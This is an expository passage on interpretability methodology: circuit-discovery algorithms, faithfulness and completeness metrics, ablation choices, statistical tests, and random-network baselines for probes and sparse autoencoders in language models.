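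Each edge that ACDC deletes changes the network in which it tests the next one. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) therefore lists the order in which ACDC visits edges as an important setting. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC deletes the first one it visits, because the other still works, and then keeps the second. The resulting circuit includes only one of the model's two routes. The search is also slow because it tests edges one at a time.

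Ranking is much faster. The researcher scores every edge with EAP or EAP-IG, keeps the top few hundred or thousand, and drops any that no longer connect the input to the output. But scoring edges separately can leave out one that the others depend on, so the researcher has to run the candidate circuit to know whether it works. On subject–verb agreement, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared circuits of about 250 edges. The EAP circuit overlapped more with the one from exact patching than the EAP-IG circuit did, yet it performed much worse, probably because it lacked an edge from the input to MLP 0. On IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that included 90% of the nodes in the published circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

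Another approach is to learn which edges to keep. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, that sets the mix of its normal value and its replacement. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the original while removing as many edges as possible. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used this on CodeLlama-13B, about 100 times the size of the models that automated searches usually handled at the time.

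Mask training can keep edges that matter only in combination. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first discards the edges with the lowest EAP scores and then trains masks on the rest. The first cut has to be lenient because some necessary components, such as S-Inhibition Heads, can score low on their own. Mask training uses a minimum share of edges to remove, and if that share is 95%, a GPT-2 small circuit can have at most 1,624 of the 32,491 edges. Training optimises the masks for nearly the same quantity that the researcher later reports, so the final score has to come from prompts not used in training.

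### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m(M)$ be the average output measure for the full model, $m(C)$ its value when only circuit $C$ runs normally, and $m(\emptyset)$ its value when the researcher ablates everything. The usual normalised score, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses with mean ablation, is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

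To measure completeness, the researcher ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running and applies the same formula. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 with everything ablated, 3 for the circuit alone and 1.5 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is $(3+1)/(4+1)=0.8$ and completeness is $(1.5+1)/(4+1)=0.5$. The circuit can do most of the task, but the rest of the model can still do half of it.

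The published 87% for IOI is $3.10/3.56$, from an older formula that doesn't subtract a baseline. If ablating everything had left a logit difference of 1, the normalised score for the same circuit would be $2.10/2.56$, or 82%. In some papers, a lower score is better. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, use "faithfulness" for the KL divergence between the model and the circuit.

The score can go above 1, so it is not a percentage of behaviour explained. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences with a temporary grammatical ambiguity and found a circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48. Two circuits in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. A score far above 1 suggests that the circuit leaves out components that normally suppress the answer, which makes it a poor copy of the model even though it does better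 on the task.

Any circuit becomes faithful if it is large enough, since the whole model scores exactly 1. Researchers therefore plot faithfulness against size and summarise the curve with either the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve, or the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and 1. If a method's circuits scored 1.3 over half the range of sizes and 0.7 over the other half, CPR would be 1, as if every circuit matched the model, while CMD would be 0.3. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) gives small circuits more weight, because the aim is to locate the behaviour in a few components. It also adds a removal score, *kill*, which is the effect of ablating the circuit divided by the effect of ablating everything. In the earlier example, kill would be $2.5/5=0.5$, which is one minus the completeness.

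The completeness test that Wang and colleagues ran on IOI is stricter. For a set of heads $K$ removed from both the circuit and the model, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, and it should be small for every $K$. Nobody can try every set, so the result depends on how hard the researcher looks. The smaller IOI circuit without backup heads already failed on random sets and on whole classes of heads, but when a greedy search picked the sets, the published circuit did about equally badly.

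A circuit is minimal if every component is needed. Suppose a circuit contains two identical parts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough to produce the answer. Deleting one head of $C_1$ has no effect, because $C_2$ still produces the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore count a component as needed if deleting it affects performance after *some* other set of components has been removed. All 26 IOI heads passed this test, with each deletion changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This standard is lenient because the researcher may choose a different set for each head.

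### Testing what the parts compute

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests claims about what a component does, which none of these scores do. The researcher draws the proposed explanation as a small graph of steps, matches each step to a part of the model, and swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

In one of its examples, each input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the network records whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines them with an "or", and part C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so swapping A's activation between them should not change the output. C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, choosing a random permitted replacement at every step, and then compares average performance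 with that of the original model.

For the greater-than task, we might propose that the heads pass on only the two-digit start year. We would replace their output on "The war lasted from the year 1732" with their output on a sentence about a different event in 1632. If we proposed that they pass on only the decade, we could also use their output on a sentence whose year ends in 38. If the model's cutoff then blurred or moved, the decade proposal would be wrong.

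Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because it better tests the claim that a component doesn't matter for a task. That claim usually means that the component carries no relevant information about the prompt, not that the network would work if the component's output were zero. Resampling keeps the component's values realistic and removes only their connection to the prompt.

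Scrubbing checks which inputs a part treats alike, so it can't distinguish explanations that group the inputs in the same way. For example, a part that records "the first number is 3 or less" would pass the test for "the first number is above 3". A vague hypothesis also passes easily because it permits few swaps, so a good score is weak evidence unless the hypothesis is specific. The method needs a separate copy of the input for every path through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Redwood Research demonstrated it on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance and on a two-layer language model. Geiger (2025) later described causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis in terms of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one.

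### Statistical tests on published circuits

We can't tell from a faithfulness of 87% alone whether a circuit meets any particular standard. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements into statistical tests and ran them on six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the right circuit was known. The others were IOI, greater-than, an induction circuit that continues repeated text, and a docstring circuit that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

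The preservation test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the full model on a prompt. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and the test allows a margin of ten percentage points either way. The localisation test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. If the same prompts remain easy or hard after the removal, the remaining network still contains some information about the task.

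The minimality test compares each edge in a circuit with useless edges. To create these, it adds a random path to the circuit, then deletes one of the new edges and records how much the score changes. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and flags an original edge if its effect is larger than the added edge's in significantly fewer than 90% of the repetitions.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the full model | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
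|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | none (identical scores) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main text reports a pass, while the appendix reports that fewer than half the edges were significant.

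The preservation failures are less serious than they look, because the test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that loses by a hundredth of a logit on every prompt fails, while one that wins by 5 logits on half the prompts and loses by 5 on the others passes. Passing the localisation test is weak evidence, because it only means the test detected no relationship. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault, and the induction data set had only 40 sequences.

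The minimality result is more useful in practice. Removing about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the finding that every IOI head is needed, because a head can be needed even if some of its connections aren't.

Shi and colleagues also found that replacing the activations of the IOI or greater-than circuit with activations from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing those of the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. A likely explanation is that replacing everything produces a consistent run on another prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. Whatever the cause, $m(\emptyset)$ in the faithfulness formula is not always the worst possible score, and completeness can fall below 0.

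### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. They then varied only how they scored the published IOI circuit, leaving the circuit itself unchanged.

The original 87% came from replacing the output of whole heads with its mean, computed separately at each token position. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. Ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median score well over 100%, even though this setup most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did using resampled activations instead of the mean. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence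 than when the other name did.

The same circuit outputs can also give different scores depending on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

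Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. The IOI circuit matches the model on average partly because overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found an effect of name order when it used EAP to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on prompts where the repeated name comes second scored −0.12 on those prompts but 0.20 on prompts where the repeated name comes first. The circuit found on the latter prompts scored only 0.12 on them. A low score can therefore come from the prompts as well as from the circuit.

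Miller and colleagues also show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. One of the compiled Tracr models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the correct circuit includes the edge. The edge can be left out under resampling, which preserves the information because the positions are the same in every input. An earlier evaluation searched with resampling but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, and all three of its methods, including ACDC, appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the search and the reference circuit, and ablated edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

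Some of this variation is legitimate, since the position edge is part of one question and not the other. But the order of averaging and the number of prompts behind a mean aren't properties of the model, so a score that depends on them needs more data or a clearer definition.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

The ablation could also mislead someone choosing between two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two equal-sized circuits. It used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained models: IOI (963 edges), greater-than (235 edges), docstring completion (24 edges) and acronym prediction (8 heads). It also used ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models with built-in mechanisms.

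Each circuit $S$ gets two scores. Validation faithfulness $F$ is the negative KL divergence from the full model's output on 100 prompts,

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $a$ is the type of replacement (resampling, mean or zero), $p_M$ the full model's output distribution and $p_{S,a}$ the circuit's. Held-out agreement $Q$ is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit's answer matches the full model's, including its mistakes. On greater-than, $Q$ is instead the share of predicted years that are later than the start year. $Q$ always uses resampling, with activations from three other prompts for each test prompt.

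For a pair of circuits, call the one with higher $Q$ the better circuit, $B$, and the other the worse one, $W$. The pair is misranked if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

Ties count as pairs but not as misrankings.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the candidates by editing known circuits rather than running a search algorithm. They replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit with the same number of components from outside it. On the four pretrained-model tasks, $F$ with resampling misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of candidate pairs. On greater-than, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero replacement, slightly worse than chance. In those zero-replacement misrankings, the circuit that $F$ ranked higher had a $Q$ 25.5 points lower on average than the alternative.

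They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns edge masks) 30 times each on every task. The table gives the share of candidate pairs misranked on the four pretrained-model tasks. Both circuits in a pair come from the same method and task.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
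| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. When we replace the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unusual inputs and may behave differently than in the full model. A circuit could then score well because it works well with the replaced signals rather than because it matches the model's normal computation.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results, half of them from resampling. Each pair had a gap in $Q$ of at least 0.5 points and was misranked on both the validation and held-out prompts. They restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and checked whether $F$ then ranked the pair correctly. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, ranging from about 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set corrected the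 ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, a set at the 5% level was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

### How far the misranking result goes

Whether one circuit is "better" than another depends on $Q$, which is measured with most of the model replaced. If the replacements distort $F$, they can distort $Q$ too. The 53.4% for greater-than therefore shows that zero replacement and resampling often rank circuits in opposite orders, but not that resampling ranks them correctly. The two methods should disagree in the case of Miller and colleagues' position edge. The published docstring circuit has a $Q$ of only 34%, so either the circuit reproduces little of the model's behaviour or $Q$ is a poor test of whether it does.

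$F$ and $Q$ also measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, but it gives the wrong answer. One that gives 99% and 1% gives the right answer with a divergence of 1.57. The first circuit scores better on KL and the second on answer agreement, and either ranking is reasonable. Geng and colleagues acknowledge the difference and show that resampling also misranks pairs under other metrics. On the same search results, it misranked 16.4% of pairs by logit difference and 17.6% by probability difference, compared with 18.0% by KL.

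But changing the measure can have a large effect on a particular task. With zero replacement on the edited greater-than circuits, the counts in the paper's appendix give a misranking rate of 25% for logit difference, less than half the rate for KL. On IOI, the rate is 79% for logit difference and 20% for KL, so neither measure is reliable on both tasks with zero replacement.

Under resampling, most misranked pairs differed little in $Q$. Among the search results from pretrained models, the median gap for a misranked pair was 0.67 points. With 100 prompts and three replacements each, that gap amounts to two answers out of 300 on tasks with one answer per prompt, and a fresh set of prompts could easily reverse the order. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs, or 0.7% of all pairs compared, had a gap of 5 points or more. EAP-IG's high misranking rate partly reflects how similar its circuits were.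 On greater-than, for example, their average $Q$ was 99.7%, which left little room for them to differ. A useful control would be to rank the circuits by answer agreement on the validation prompts and see how often even that ranking disagrees with $Q$.

The restoration experiment is weaker evidence than 96 out of 100 suggests. With 50 attempts per pair, a correction can happen by chance. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, so we don't know the chance rate. Restoring the same kinds of signals to correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration makes the ranking worse. Restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not compute, as Geng and colleagues note. The experiment shows that rankings can depend on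 a few replaced inputs, but not that the restored ranking is the true one.

A small advantage in faithfulness is poor evidence that one circuit is better than another of the same size, and the choice of replacement can change which one scores higher. Agreement between measures helps less than one might hope, since the circuit with lower $Q$ scored better on all three of KL, logit difference and probability difference in 8.5% of comparisons across the three replacements. The results do not show that selecting circuits by faithfulness under resampling often yields a much worse one, and they provide little evidence about whether either circuit is the real mechanism.

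### What to report

A paper should report the raw averages for the full model, the circuit, the model without the circuit and the fully ablated model, so that readers can calculate faithfulness and completeness with or without the baseline. It should also give the formula, the order of averaging, and whether the ablation acts on heads or edges and at which token positions. A test of a claim about edges should ablate edges.

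Researchers should report circuit size with every score, both as an edge count and as a share of all edges, along with the scores of smaller and larger circuits from the same method. Before comparing two methods, they should match the circuit sizes.

At least two replacements are worth running, such as resampling from matched prompts and a mean over a stated set. If they disagree, the researcher should try to find out which information one removes and the other keeps. The same runs can supply several measures. For instance, Bayat Makou and colleagues report KL divergence, accuracy, accuracy after removing the circuit, and the fraction of edges.

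Researchers should use separate prompts for finding circuits, choosing among them and calculating the final score. They should also report the scores for individual prompts, with the median, the spread, the worst cases and a breakdown by sentence template. To compare two circuits, they can repeatedly resample the test prompts, keeping both circuits' scores for each prompt together, and look at the range of score differences. If that range includes zero, the data don't show which circuit is better.

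## Comparing results with random baselines and null models

To judge whether a faithfulness score is impressive, we need to compare it with a baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives when the claimed mechanism is absent. If the baseline comes from a whole network known to lack the mechanism, such as one with random weights, researchers call that network a null model.

### What each baseline can rule out

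The usual options differ in how much of the trained model they keep.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a better result than the baseline's rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained model and the number of edges | Any circuit this large would do as well |
| A simple ranking, such as activation size | The trained model | A cheaper score would pick equally good components |
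| Shuffled labels | The activations and the analysis | The analysis finds a pattern whatever the labels are |
| Re-initialised layers | The rest of the trained model | The result doesn't depend on what those layers learned |
| Fully randomised weights | The architecture and the input text | An untrained network gives the same result |
| An early training checkpoint | The architecture and whatever the model had learned by then | The result was there before the model could do the task |

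A good simple baseline for attribution patching ranks components by how much their activations change between the two prompts, without using the gradient. If the resulting circuits are as faithful as those from attribution patching, the gradient did not make the circuits more faithful.

For a shuffled-label baseline, the researcher keeps the activations, assigns the labels at random and retrains the probe. The retrained probe should do no better than guessing on new prompts. If it does better, the analysis has a flaw, such as test examples in the training set. But this baseline can't show whether the original probe uses information that was already in the input.

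The researcher has to repeat the whole analysis on each null model, including any search. Someone who reports the best of 12 layers in the real model should also take the best of 12 in each null model.

Circuit faithfulness is hard to measure in a model with random weights. A random GPT-2 has no real preference between "Mary" and "John", so the usual faithfulness formula divides by a number close to zero. If the random weights are small, the output is nearly uniform on every prompt, so almost any circuit will have a low KL divergence from the full model. Using random circuits in the trained model as the baseline avoids both problems.

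### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced randomisation tests for image recognition. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that a plain edge detector, which uses nothing from the network, produces pictures that look much like saliency maps, so a map can look convincing just because it traces the outline of an object.

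If a map explains a network, it should change when the weights change. For a model that computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient explanation is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in real networks by randomising all the weights at once, randomising them cumulatively layer by layer, and randomising single layers while keeping the others fixed. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, gives guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples of methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

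However, the result of such a test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. Ordinary backpropagation also passed, so the test no longer gave a reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation. When a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may look alike because there is little else to highlight.

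### Finding sentiment in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem in BERT, an older language model, with randomised weights. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The analysis split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and checked whether each component correlated with sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success, even though the network was untrained.

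Chance can explain the correlations. At the 5% level, about one test in 20 will be significant when there is no real effect, so 600 tests would give about 30 false positives. The demonstration deliberately did not correct for this. Attribution research can involve many more tests. Testing all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small would give about 1,625 false positives, and testing only its 144 heads would still give about seven.

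The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 144 heads, each head would need a p-value below about 0.00035. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results. This aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the accepted results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any false positives.

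The probe's success requires a different comparison, because there may be real information in a random network's activations. The paper's solution is to run the same analysis on many null models. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real model's score, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ is the score of null model $b$ out of $B$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{1 + B}$$

If none of 99 null models scores as high as the real one, $p = 1/100 = 0.01$. If three do, $p = 4/100 = 0.04$. Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real model as one of the draws, so $p$ can never be zero. The smallest possible value depends on the number of null models. With 20, it is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

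The Bonferroni correction therefore takes a lot of compute, because we would need at least 2,879 null models to get a p-value below 0.00035 for a single head. We can use fewer null models if we record the highest score of any head in each one and compare the real heads with those maximum scores. A head that scores higher than all 99 maxima has $p = 0.01$ even after accounting for the other 143 heads, provided that the heads' scores are on a comparable scale.

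The test doesn't remove false positives completely. A random network will still pass at the 5% level up to one time in 20.

### When a significant result is still small

The paper then applied the test to trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random re-initialisations. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. This is probably because even a random BERT gives different words different vectors, and the average over a sentence still contains some information about its words. A probe can therefore learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews without using anything BERT learned in training.

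The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a difference. The result shows that these probes are poor evidence of learned sentiment processing, though BERT may still have learned some.

For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the null models, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple guess. The other layers also contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the network, and remained after those vectors passed through random layers.

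In the most useful example, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised the transformer layers. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning the probe explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the last random layer, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

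If the null models' $R^2$ values average 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.002, then a trained model at 0.430 is 25 standard deviations above their average. That number is large because the null models differ so little from one another. We can be almost certain that training helped, but it raised $R^2$ by only 0.05.

The same can happen with accuracy. Suppose guessing gives 50%, random networks 70% and the trained model 74%. The four-point gain could easily have a p-value of 0.01, yet random networks already achieve 20 of the trained model's 24 points above guessing. A paper should therefore report all three accuracies along with the p-value.

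### Learned features in random transformers

Random baselines have been especially important for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores a direction for each one. To check whether features are interpretable, researchers often have a language model describe each feature from the text that activates it most, then test how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

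In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with two versions that had randomised weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings, and with the checkpoints from before training. They also ran a control in which they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

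In many settings, the trained and random models had similar interpretability scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. The scores separated trained from random models better at the smallest sizes. At the largest size, the trained and random models' scores were so close that a high average score was no evidence that the features came from training.

The descriptions could also be much more abstract than the features. In one random version of the largest model, the three strongest examples for a feature all contained the token "Stark", from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the automated description referred to individuals or entities with authority over something.

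Heap and colleagues found more of the difference between trained and random models by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in random models mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. We would expect this if later layers represent more abstract concepts, though a wide spread doesn't prove that a feature is abstract. The noise control had the widest spread, and its descriptions were poor.

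### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at random values, and another froze the encoder. A third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. Fully trained autoencoders should have scored much higher than these baselines if the usual metrics measured how well an autoencoder had learned the model's features.

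The main results were close, with the baselines scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing tests how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment. Causal editing changes feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language it associates with Paris.

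Each of these figures comes from the best baseline for that measure, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The fuller results for one common type of autoencoder, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
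| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder did well at probing but badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, and the frozen decoder achieved about 87% of the fully trained version's improvement over that score. Probing is partly another multiple-comparisons problem, because the test picks the best of 73,728 dictionary features for each concept, and some random features will match a concept by luck.

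Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training's advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

The soft-frozen decoder isn't really random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of coming close to any particular model feature. But it could still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to its starting point, and the encoder remains free to learn. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a learned part of only 0.31, the probing score fell to 0.637 and the editing score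 to 0.681. These scores are still respectable, but the drop shows that the learned part had been contributing.

Their other experiment used artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features on average, drawn from 3,200, and some features were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. A feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Three of the autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

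How often the features occurred partly explains the large difference between 71% and 7–9%. Given the distribution in the experiment, the most common 8% of features should account for about 55% of all activations, so an autoencoder can reproduce much of the variance while missing nearly all of the rare features. Uneven frequencies weren't the only problem, because when every feature was equally common, the same three types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance and still recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

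TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one. So good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, and the experiments don't show that the features an autoencoder finds are meaningless.

### A baseline that separates signal from chance

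In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found a much clearer difference from chance. They studied how models choose between people and inanimate causes when completing sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". An examiner should be a person, but the cause of blindness may be an object or event. The score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

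They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, increasing the number of edges until faithfulness reached at least 85%. Qwen needed 1.74% of its edges, while the other models needed roughly 7–13%. They then drew random circuits of the same size from each model.

The discovered circuits beat the random ones by 87.6 points in GPT-2, 93.5 in Llama, 87.9 in Gemma and 85.6 in Qwen. The discovered circuits scored between 86% and 92%, so the random circuits scored about zero. The number of edges alone therefore didn't explain the result.

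Still, random edges are easy to beat. If a circuit keeps 7% of edges at random, the chance that it keeps all three edges of a particular route is only 0.03%. Even a mediocre ranking could do much better by keeping some connected routes, so beating this baseline doesn't show that EAP-IG found the best edges.

Punzo and colleagues also ran a harder comparison. From each full model, they removed either the 20 highest-ranked edges or another set of 20 that EAP-IG had also ranked highly. These other sets included consecutive groups from ranks 21–200 and 100 random samples from the same range. The table shows the remaining faithfulness, so a lower number means more damage.

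| Model | Top 20 edges removed | Most damaging group of consecutive ranks | Most damaging of 100 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

In every model, the top 20 did more damage than any of the 100 samples. By the earlier formula, the p-value for each model is $1/101$, or just under 0.01. The difference is also large, since even the most damaging sample left more than half of the behaviour intact.

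But part of the difference may come from the edges' position in the network. Only the verb differs between the paired prompts, so everything the model uses to tell them apart has to leave the input through a limited number of edges. The connection from the input to the first MLP had one of the highest scores. Removing such a bottleneck would cause a lot of damage even if the computation that followed had little to do with animacy. A stricter baseline would replace each edge with a random one of the same type from a similar layer. The existing comparisons show that EAP-IG found edges with unusually large effects, but not that those edges form a mechanism specific to animacy.

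### Matching the null model to the claim

One objection to random networks is that they have real structure, so a method that finds something in them isn't necessarily wrong. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves. Suppose an input $x$ is a mixture of a few active features $z$, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ holds the feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

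$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are still active. A sparse autoencoder that finds them has correctly described something in the random network that training didn't create. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with non-linear layers can make their inputs look sparser.

These methods do sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and another study in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that text may be unusual because many words and concepts are rare, so a random network that merely preserves the words would already have features that are easy to describe.

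Whether a match with a random network is a problem therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a layer contains information about where places are, a probe that succeeds on new place names and beats shuffled labels is enough, even if the embeddings already contained that information. If the claim is that the layers *compute* location, the right null model keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the layers. Randomising the embeddings as well would make the test too easy, because the trained model could beat the null model just by having better embeddings.

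The scale of the random weights matters too. Heap and colleagues drew random weights for each matrix with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. On several measures, the resulting networks were closer to the trained model than the untrained checkpoint was. A difference between a trained model and its untrained checkpoint can therefore reflect the scale of the weights as well as what the model has learned.

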